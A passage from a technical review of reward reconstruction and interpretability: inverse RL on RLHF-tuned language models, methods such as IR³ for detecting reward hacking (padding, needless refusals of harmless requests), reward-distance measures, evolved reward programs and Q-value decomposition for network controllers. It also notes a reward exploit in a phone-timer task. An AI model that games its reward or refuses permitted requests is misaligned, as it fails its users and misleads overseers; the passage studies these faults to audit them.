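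In general, the best model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x)

The first term is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, and the second term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. An investigator who knows only the probabilities in the example can calculate ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the first answer and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the second. Subtracting the second answer's reward from the first's cancels the constant term and leaves a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39.

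The inferred reward depends as much on the starting model as on the tuned one. If the starting model had given the two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, we would infer from the same tuned model that the reward favours the second answer by 0.81, even though the tuned model gives the first answer four times as often.

The constant makes the reward only partially identifiable, though the ambiguity is fairly mild. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 produce the same model as rewards of 101.39 and 100, so the investigator can compare two answers to one prompt but not answers to different prompts. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also unknown. More seriously, the formula assumes that training reached the optimum. If the developers had stopped training early, when the two answers had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the log-ratios would give a reward difference of 0.85 instead of 1.39.

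Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to avoid needing a separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model until its log-ratios fit the human comparisons. *From r to Q* (2024) applies the idea to single tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. At that level, the model's outputs can serve as Q-values.

### Trouble with log-ratios

Anyone with both models' probabilities can calculate a log-ratio for any answer. It is a poor reward to audit, though, for several reasons.

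Very unlikely tokens distort the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 9.2, though both models would almost never write that token. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by weighting each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

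An answer's length also distorts the reconstructed reward, because the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. *LaSeR* (2025) plots this sum for 32 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at one competition mathematics problem. Longer attempts tended to have higher sums, even though wrong solutions are generally longer than right ones.

The log-ratio also depends heavily on wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared it with a conventional reward model, which has a separate output for the score. They trained both kinds on the same data from the same six language models. The log-ratio was usually less accurate than the conventional model on paraphrased or translated answers, because raising the probability of one answer doesn't necessarily raise the probability of another with the same meaning. It did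 as well or better on mathematics and code.

In another of their experiments, the task was to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The log-ratio picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model didn't write a single correct route itself, so sampling its answers would not have revealed that the log-ratio contained this information.

The result can also be hard to interpret, because the formula gives a reward for any two models that can produce the same answers, whether or not a reward contributed to their differences. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 into Meta's Llama 3.2, though neither company made its model by tuning the other's. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, this reward ranked "Freedom" highest and "Love" lowest, apart from a formatting mark.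 "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) likewise recovers a reward from models that developers had tuned only to imitate examples.

### Early attempts on small models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to recover a separate reward function from a model after RLHF. They tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then applied maximum-margin IRL, which searches for a reward that scores the tuned model's outputs above the starting model's by a clear margin. They modeled this reward as a weighted sum of the starting model's internal activations and trained only the weights in that sum.

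The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But the training examples were 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic online comments, which apparently stood in for outputs before and after tuning. The researchers call these perfect demonstrations. Learning a reward from such examples is close to training a new toxicity classifier. Their appendix also shows that the smaller model's reward correctly classified only 50% of toxic test comments and 99% of the others. That is about 75% accuracy on a balanced test set, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 84%.

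When the original RLHF had barely changed the smaller model, the recovered reward did no better than chance, as expected if there was no change to explain. Training for 60 rounds produced 60 different rewards. Eight of them classified comments about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the starting models on the recovered rewards. The smaller model's rate of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward, and to 6.7% with the true reward. The larger model is a weak test of the method because even the true reward only lowered its rate from 23.7% to 22.2%.

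In a follow-up by the same group, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or nearly tied. About 6% of outputs were toxic from a model retrained on the resulting reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The results also show that a reward can classify better while resembling the true reward less. Standard maximum-entropy IRL had a classification score (F1) of 0.76 and a distance of 0.71 from the true reward. The best classifier had a score of 0.80 but a larger distance of 0.82, although the paper's text describes it as the closest.

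In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards and updated it in five rounds with more pairs of answers. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, the average reward ranked 77% of pairs correctly for toxicity and 73% for helpfulness. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the spread of the distribution identified the affected answers much better than the average reward or a toxicity classifier did.

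They also retrained a model on the reward from the first round, when the distribution was still wide. The model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Retraining on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text. A narrow distribution means only that few rewards of the assumed form, here a weighted sum of fixed features, fit the data, so the inferred reward could still be wrong.

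### IR³: from samples to a scorecard

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) went further with *IR³* (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification), which tries to break the recovered reward into parts. The method uses answers sampled from the model before and after fine-tuning, and doesn't need access to the reward model or the training logs.

**Contrastive IRL.** For each prompt, the investigator collects one answer from the tuned model and four from the starting model. A separate network R scores all five, and training teaches it to pick out the tuned model's answer. The probability it assigns to answer i is

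exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ)), where the sum is over all five answers.

The two-answer example shows why this recovers the reward. If each model gives one answer and the answers differ, either the tuned model gave the first answer and the starting model the second (probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), or the reverse (probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). In such pairs, the first answer therefore comes from the tuned model four times out of five. A network that predicts this correctly has to score the first answer ln 4 higher than the second, which is the same reward difference as before. The constant Z(x) cancels, so there is no need to add up probabilities over every possible answer.

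Like the log-ratio, this method determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and it sets β to 1. Its advantage is that it produces a standalone network, whose internals the investigator can examine separately from the language model.

**The scorecard.** The last step of the reward network is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal layer. Those numbers are hard to interpret individually, so Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They add a term to its training that penalises any error that would change the reward. Because the last step is a sum, the reward then splits into one contribution per feature:

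R ≈ c + Σ ωᵢ · fᵢ

where fᵢ is how active feature i is in a given answer, ωᵢ is how much reward each unit of activity adds, and c is a constant.

To compute the **hacking index**, the investigator now needs a set of answers known to be hacked, typically 100 to 500. For each feature, the investigator subtracts its usual average contribution from its average on the hacked answers, then divides by the contribution's standard deviation. Beigi and colleagues flag a feature if it adds to the reward of hacked answers and its index is above 2.

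Suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but contributes 1.1 on hacked answers. Its index is 2.7, so the method flags it. A feature for answering the question might contribute 2.0 on hacked answers, but if it usually contributes 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its index is only 0.2. If the method didn't subtract the usual contribution, it would mostly flag features that matter in every answer.

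### How closely the reconstruction matched

To measure accuracy, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on five existing reward models and tried to recover each one. Rank correlation is 1 when two rewards put all answers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The last column shows how GPT-4 compared answers from the original tuned model with those from a model retrained on the recovered reward, where 50% means the two models did equally well.

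| Reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum correlation, but in the results it is the maximum. The agreement is still high, including among the highest-scoring answers, where reward hacking is most likely. About nine-tenths of the answers in the top 10% under one reward were also in the top 10% under the other.

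Retraining is a harder test than correlation because optimising a model against a reward can amplify small errors in it. The average true reward rose from 2.15 for the starting model to 4.41 for the retrained one, close to the original tuned model's 4.55. The probabilities matched less well, as the retrained model's divergence from the tuned model was 0.024, about half the starting model's 0.046.

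DPO did slightly better on every measure when the researchers gave it the tuned model's answers as the preferred ones. Someone who only wants a copy of the tuned model therefore doesn't need contrastive IRL, which is worth using only if the scorecard is useful.

### Finding the hacked answers

Beigi and colleagues tested the scorecard on three kinds of reward hacking. One was synthetic, with the model trained on an imperfect proxy for a known "gold" reward that represented true quality. The other two were padding answers and refusing harmless requests. The researchers scored each answer by the total contribution of its flagged features and measured how often a hacked answer scored higher than a clean one. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would give 0.5.

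| Type of hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule for that type | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features performed best each time, though a simple rule came fairly close on padding. The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, meaning that over 90% of flagged items are hacks, but the reported results don't include that figure. Precision depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hacked answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.9. If one answer in a hundred is hacked, only about one flag in fifteen will be correct.

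For padding, the method flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like filler. For refusals, it flagged 19, which covered refusal templates, hedging and appeals to safety. The researchers present these groups as something the method found without being told what to look for, which seems too generous because the hacked examples had already directed its search. GPT-4o also named each feature by summarising passages from those same examples, so the names were likely to suggest hacking whatever the feature did elsewhere.

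Their attempts at repair are better evidence that the flagged features matter. In one version, they subtracted the flagged part of the reward, with a penalty, and trained the tuned model again. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the synthetic test, the gap between the proxy and gold rewards fell from 1.86 to 0.41. Existing remedies such as a stronger KL penalty achieved less. Removing arbitrarily flagged features should not have reduced the specific fault so much.

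### What an auditor could rely on

An auditor of a deployed model would not know the true reward, as these researchers did, so they could not use it to tell when a reconstruction had failed. The auditor could still retrain a model on the recovered reward and compare its behaviour with the original's, but that misses errors on prompts nobody tries. If neither model ever writes a certain kind of answer, there is no evidence about its reward, as with the jump from A to G in the corridor. The reward network's score for that kind of answer then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

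That generalisation may not be neutral. Christian and colleagues found that conventional reward models keep preferences from the language models they are built on, even after training on identical human data. The network in contrastive IRL also starts from a pretrained model, so some of what an auditor reads in the scorecard could come from that model. Beigi and colleagues got similar correlations with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which is somewhat reassuring, but an overall correlation could hide a bias on a particular subject.

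The need for labelled examples is probably the most serious practical limit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know what hacking looks like in a domain before the index can find the features behind it. Without labels, an auditor could still read through the features with the largest contributions, but the reported detection scores don't measure how well that would work.

It is also unclear whether IR³ works on larger models. Its experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues leave models above 70 billion to future work. No other group appears to have published a replication or a test on a larger model. All the reconstruction experiments concern single answers to single prompts, not tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

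Even a perfect reconstruction would not show whether the tuned model represents the reward. The Gemma and Llama comparison shows that very little is needed for such a reward to exist. Beigi and colleagues ask only that their reward explain the change in behaviour, not that it match the one used in training. The features on the scorecard belong to the reward network they trained afterwards, not to the tuned model. A tuned model that pads its answers might contain something like a preference for length, or it might have acquired many separate habits that make answers longer. Distinguishing these possibilities would require probes and interventions on the tuned model itself, which the IR³ experiments did not include.

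## Inspecting learned reward functions in gridworlds and control tasks

An auditor can run a reconstructed reward network on any answer and get a score, but can't easily tell why a score is high. Engineers face the same problem when they learn a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons and want to check it before training a policy on it. Small games and simulated robots are good for studying this problem because researchers usually know the true reward and can test their guesses about the learned one.

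### A reward for not seeing the goal

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They argued that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict the driver's turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport.

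They used three methods. Gradient saliency measures how much a slight change in each input pixel would change the reward. Occlusion blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Counterfactual inputs are images made by hand to test a particular guess, including images the game could never produce.

In the main gridworld used by Michaud and colleagues, a goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. They trained a reward network on an expert's moves to predict the true reward from the images before and after each move. The environment's own code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. Saliency maps showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second image, so it must have computed the reward differently. They guessed that it gave 0 if a goal was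 visible in the second image and 1 if not. This rule works in training because an agent standing on the goal hides it.

Hand-made images supported the guess. With the goal erased, the reward was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals, one of them under the agent, the reward was close to 0, and with many goals it was negative.

The researchers then put a goal in both corners. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, yet a policy trained on it did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. Covering a goal still left one fewer in view, so reaching a goal was still the agent's best option. The same reward would fail badly in a room with an object that deleted every goal, because the agent would head for that object.

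In the Atari game Breakout, occlusion showed that the learned reward depended mostly on the ball, as one would hope. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the score in the same frame as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. The Seaquest network could therefore predict the reward just by detecting a change in the score's pixels. When the researchers hid the score, the Breakout reward stayed the same and the Seaquest reward became noisy.

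With the score hidden, a policy trained on the learned reward earned 35% as much as one trained on the true reward in Breakout (90 against 259) and 58% as much in Seaquest (540 against 934), although the saliency maps suggest that the Breakout reward was the sounder one. Saliency treats all changes in the output as equally important, but they don't affect behaviour equally. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs without changing the agent's behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may hardly change the outputs, but it sends the agent to the wrong place. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can find faults but can't show that there are none.

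### Counterfactual trajectories

People need a guess before they can make an image to test it. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate the comparisons automatically. Their method takes a short stretch of the agent's behaviour, constructs an alternative that starts in the same state, and shows the average reward of each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, a person might infer a penalty for swerving.

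The search for a good pair maximises a weighted sum of six criteria:

- validity, a large difference between the two average rewards
- proximity, which keeps the two stretches otherwise similar
- diversity, or how much the pair differs from those already shown
- state importance, which favours starting points where the choice of action matters
- realism, measured by how much more reward the alternative earns than the original
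- sparsity, which favours short stretches

One algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from Go programs, to try sequences of actions from each state of the original run. Another, which needs less computation, departs from the original run for three steps and then follows the agent's policy.

Wehner and colleagues tested both on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a gridworld, where the agent rescues people from a burning building. They replaced human readers with a neural network that received 46 hand-chosen features of each stretch, such as the number of people saved. The network was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards in unseen pairs. Tree search gave the most informative pairs, and random alternatives were by far the least informative. Even with tree search, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, which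 leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Of the six criteria, validity had the most consistent link between a high weight and better predictions.

No person would study 800 pairs, and the experiment covered only one reward function in one environment. The method also shows only trajectories that can really happen. Its designers count this as an advantage, but it means the method can miss distinctions that the hand-made images could show. In the gridworld with one goal, "no goal is visible" and "the agent is on the goal" give the same reward after every possible move, so no counterfactual trajectory could distinguish them.

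### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is known, an investigator can measure directly how far the learned reward is from it. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading because of potential shaping. In the corridor, the correlation between the original and shaped rewards over the four possible moves is only 0.55.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes the shaping before it compares. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical form of a reward R is

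C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M

If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and m(s) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change. The term for s′ works in the same way. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

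The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

To apply this to the corridor, we have to define rewards for jumps between any two cells. Every arrival at G earns 1, and the shaped version adds the shaping term to every jump. For the shaped reward, m is 0.483 at A and G and −0.017 at B, and M is 0.317. The move from A to B has the canonical reward 0.45 − 0.015 − 0.483 − 0.285 = −0.33, the same as under the original reward.

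| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | EPIC form of both | STARC form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.09 |
| A, right | 0 | 0.45 | −0.33 | 0 |
| B, left | 0 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| B, right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last column belongs to a later method, described below.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even if the transitions change. The limit is the product of the distance, the size of the reward and 16K/(1 − γ), where K is large if the coverage distribution gives little probability to moves that the optimal policies make. When γ is 0.9, 16K/(1 − γ) is at least 160, so the guarantee is loose unless the distance is tiny.

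They also showed that the choice of moves can hide a loophole. For a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal, they designed a reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
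|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When rewards are compared on random moves alone or expert moves alone, Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards, although it trains the worst policy. A mixture of random and expert moves reveals the flaw, because the expert often gets round the wall and the random moves then stray from the goal. However, Gleave and colleagues already knew where the loophole was when they chose their examples.

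### Impossible moves

The average m(s) includes jumps that can't happen, such as the one from A to G in the corridor. If a learned reward is correct on all four possible moves but gives −100 for that jump, its EPIC distance from the true reward is about 0.72, roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in practice. For a simulated robot arm, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to labelled rewards (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on the preference-based reward had a return of 33, against 82 for the other. The paper's own distance, which uses a transition model to keep comparisons close to possible moves, ranked the two correctly.

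Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further with a family of distances that depend on the environment's transitions. One way to compute the canonical form is to pick any policy, find its state values V under the reward in question, and take

c(R)(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ · V(s′) ]

For the policy that always moves right, this gives the last column of the corridor table. Each entry is how much an action loses compared with moving right, and the losses of 0.09 and 0.19 are the gaps between the optimal Q-values. The impossible jump does not affect them. Because the formula averages over next states, it also cancels the S′-redistribution that EPIC does not remove. The method then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

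A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, as in Skalse and Abate's study of misspecification. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. However, the result holds only for the transitions used, while EPIC has a weaker guarantee that covers all transitions.

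Estimates from samples can also be far off. In a robot-arm task with continuous positions, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance was 1.38 for an unrelated reward and 1.71 for an opposite one, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but their absolute values meant little.

All these distances require a second reward for comparison, and outside benchmarks the true reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning rewards by several methods and trusting the largest cluster of similar results. This would help against errors specific to one method, but not against errors caused by a gap in the data that all the methods share.

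### GRACE: evolving the reward as a program

Another option is to learn a reward that people can read in the first place. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward function as Python code, using only demonstrations. The method has three phases:

1. The language model looks at an expert's trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. An evolutionary search improves them. It picks programs with a preference for those that best separate expert states from other states, then shows the language model the code, some states it scored wrongly and the rewards it gave them. The model rewrites the program, and only the best programs survive each round.
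3. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program. The states it visits join the examples that should score low, and the search resumes.

The first test was BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per task, the evolved programs scored every expert state in the test data above every non-expert state on all 20 tasks. The table gives the success rates of agents trained on three rewards. GAIL, an older method, learned a neural reward from 2,000 trajectories per task.

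| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort balls into rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks at once | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained on GRACE's reward programs can outperform agents trained on the true reward because the programs also reward progress, while the true reward comes only at the end. Sapora and colleagues designed the three tasks marked "new" so that the language model could not have seen them in public code, and GRACE's agents did no better than the true-reward agents on any of them. On the matching-door task they did much worse, even though GRACE's program separated the test states perfectly.

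In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, agents trained on GRACE's rewards for a hopping robot scored nearly as high as those trained on the true reward (2,143 against 2,212). For a simulated humanoid, GAIL with 200 trajectories did better than GRACE (6,521 against 5,809). Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles long arrays of numbers poorly. For AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, they evolved rewards for three tasks in the clock app from 8 to 12 demonstrations each and used them to train an agent. The unsuccessful examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a reward could have told many of them apart from the demonstrations just by recognising the clock app.

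### Reading the programs

One early BabyAI program gave the full reward of 100 when the target object disappeared from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. Michaud and colleagues had to use saliency maps and hand-made images to uncover nearly the same rule. In the BabyAI program, the rule is a single line of code with a comment explaining it. A later version no longer has that line.

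Code also allows simple proofs. In the later version, only one line returns 100, and the program reaches it only if the target is directly in front of the agent. It is harder to predict what an agent will do with this reward, because the agent also earns 1/(1 + d) for each step at distance d from the target. An agent that stands beside the target without facing it gets 0.5 per step. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, doing so forever would be worth 500, far more than the 100 for finishing. Finishing is better only because episodes last at most 100 steps, which limits the total from standing there to about 48. This time limit does not appear in the reward code.

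Code comments can mislead a reader. According to a comment in the published program for the hopping robot, the robot gets a strong bonus when the first number in the state is negative. But the code adds twice the smaller of that number and zero, which is a penalty. In total, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. The program's largest bonus is for "feature 5", which is forward speed in the simulator's standard layout, but the code doesn't mention speed. Its comments describe which values are typical of the expert, not what the robot is supposed to achieve.

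A careful reading of the published reward function for setting a phone timer reveals gaps. The function looks for times written in digits in the request and assumes one minute if it finds none, so it would reward a one-minute timer when the request is for "half an hour". It also searches the whole screen for a phrase such as "5 minutes 0 seconds" without checking which app is open, so an agent asked for a five-minute timer could apparently earn the full reward by typing that phrase into a note. Demonstrations by people who really set timers would never reveal that exploit.

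The agent trains on the program itself, so the program accurately represents the agent's reward. But the demonstrations only partially identify the reward behind them, so the program may not match that reward. Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE often omitted the order in which the agent had to open two doors, and sometimes omitted where it had to drop the balls. An untrained agent seldom opens both doors in the wrong order, so its trajectories rarely reveal that the program is missing this condition. The researchers say that one relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice the missing condition first, or an agent has to produce a counterexample by chance during training.

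## Splitting and checking value estimates: controllers for video streaming and network traffic

Someone who can read a reward program still has to work out what an agent will gain from it over time. A Q-value gives the result as a single number. In the corridor, the Q-values at A are 0.9 for moving right and 0.81 for moving left, which show that moving right is better but not what makes up the difference. An engineer at a video-streaming service would want to know whether such a gap comes from sharper pictures or fewer interruptions.

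### Splitting a Q-value

Many reward functions are sums of parts that mean something to people. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the Q-value into the same parts. If the reward is R = Σ R_c, then for a fixed policy π

Q^π(s, a) = Σ Q^π_c(s, a)

where Q^π_c is the expected discounted reward of type c alone. The split is exact because all the rewards come from the same future moves, and we can add them up in any order.

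Suppose every move in the corridor subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward and entering G still adds 1. The table compares the two actions at A for an agent that always moves right afterwards.

| Action at A | Time | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.19 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Left | −0.271 | 0.81 | 0.539 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.171 |

The agent would lose 0.171 by bumping into the wall, with 0.081 coming from extra time penalties and 0.09 from reaching the goal later.

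A reward with ten or more types produces a long list of differences, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. For example, changing lanes might give a car 5 more than staying in its lane for progress, 3 more for comfort and 1 more for fuel, but 6 less for safety and 0.5 less for noise. The disadvantages total 6.5, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is progress and comfort. The explanation also includes safety, because progress alone would not outweigh it, so the reader gets three reasons instead of five.

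### Why the parts must share one policy

An older method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), learns the value of each reward component as if it were the only reward, then adds the values. This can go wrong in a version of the example with no penalty for moving and, in place of the wall beside A, a second exit that gives a coin reward of 0.6 and ends the episode.

| Move | Coins alone | Goal alone | Sum | Correct Q-value |
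|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left (exit) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, right | 0.49 | 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.9 |
| B, left | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| B, right (to G) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum counts both rewards, though the agent can collect only one. An agent that follows the sum moves right at A and left at B forever and earns no reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by finding the next action with the highest total Q-value, then updating every component as if the agent will take that action. They proved that this rule converges to the optimal policy and the correct components when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they tested some in a small gridworld where they could calculate the exact values. Networks trained with their rule had almost no error by the end, while HRA's errors stayed large.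 The HRA agent stood next to the treasure and pushed against a wall because its values still included gold it could have fetched elsewhere.

The components can also reveal faults that can't be seen in the total. In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, HRA learned large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, whose small early errors grew during training. They also found that shaping rewards, such as a bonus for approaching the landing pad, dominated the well-trained agents' decisions even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Exact potential shaping would have cancelled out when comparing actions, so either these rewards did not have that form or the estimates were inaccurate.

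### CrystalBox: a predictor beside the controller

Operators often have a finished controller that they don't want to retrain. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) leaves the controller unchanged and trains a second network to predict the controller's future return for each reward component. The paper tests this on two controllers. One chooses the quality of each few-second chunk of streamed video, and its reward combines picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The other, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data, and its reward combines throughput, latency and loss.

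In CrystalBox's main example, the video controller chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the recent history looked much the same. LIME, a feature-attribution method, listed recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the amount of buffered video for both decisions. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would lead to stalling in the first case but not in the second.

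Nobody has a good model of how an internet connection will change, so Patel and colleagues train the predictor on recorded network conditions, called traces. They replay a trace in a simulator, let the controller act, and add up the discounted rewards of each type that follow. Some runs start with an exploratory action, so the predictor also learns about actions the controller would not choose. The predictor reads the controller's internal activations instead of the raw state, which reduces the data it needs. Patel and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but this version requires access to the controller's internals.

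CrystalBox compares its method with two others that simulate possible futures at run time, one using random training traces and the other using traces similar to recent conditions. On unseen traces, CrystalBox had the lowest error for every component of the value estimates in both controllers, for both chosen and rejected actions. It took under 10 milliseconds to produce an estimate, while the alternatives took 50 to 250. When used to raise alerts, it detected most long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods missed them all.

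These errors rank the methods, but they don't show how close the predictions are to the true values, because chance affects each test return. If an action leads to a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability, a perfect prediction of 0.5 still has a squared error of 0.25. The extended version of *CrystalBox* (2023) also reports that most video traces were fast enough for the highest quality, and only a small percentage had poor conditions, where data matter most. Across all the video traces, CrystalBox still ranked first, but by a smaller margin.

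CrystalBox estimates what will happen after an action, but the controller may have chosen that action in some other way. If CrystalBox predicts a better outcome for an action that the controller rejected, either the prediction is wrong or the controller made a mistake. The next section covers the separate question of whether a network computes its own value estimates internally.

### Explanations by time step and by concept

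Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the predicted outcomes of an action by time step. On the slippery corridor floor, an agent that moves right from A reaches G on the second move with probability 0.64 and on the third with probability 0.256. If it first moves left and bumps into the wall, these probabilities are 0 and 0.64. A Q-value combines all these possibilities into one number, which is 0.86 for right and 0.77 for left.

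*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by CrystalBox's lead author, explains the decision itself. A network converts the controller's activations into scores for concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer", and a weighted sum of the scores predicts the controller's action. The predictions matched 98% of a video controller's decisions and about 93% of Aurora's. Trustee, which copies a controller into a decision tree, matched 95% of the video controller's decisions and at most 24% of Aurora's.

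Concepts can match a controller well without covering everything it computes. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026) found in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* that Agua's 16 video concepts accounted for 13% of the variation in the internal representations they examined, and its eight congestion concepts for 9%. When they kept only the largest components of that variation, they rated the congestion concepts substantially complete and the video concepts moderately complete. This second measure seems too generous, because almost any eight independent directions, even random ones, would fully cover the eight largest components.

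### Comparing estimates with actual returns

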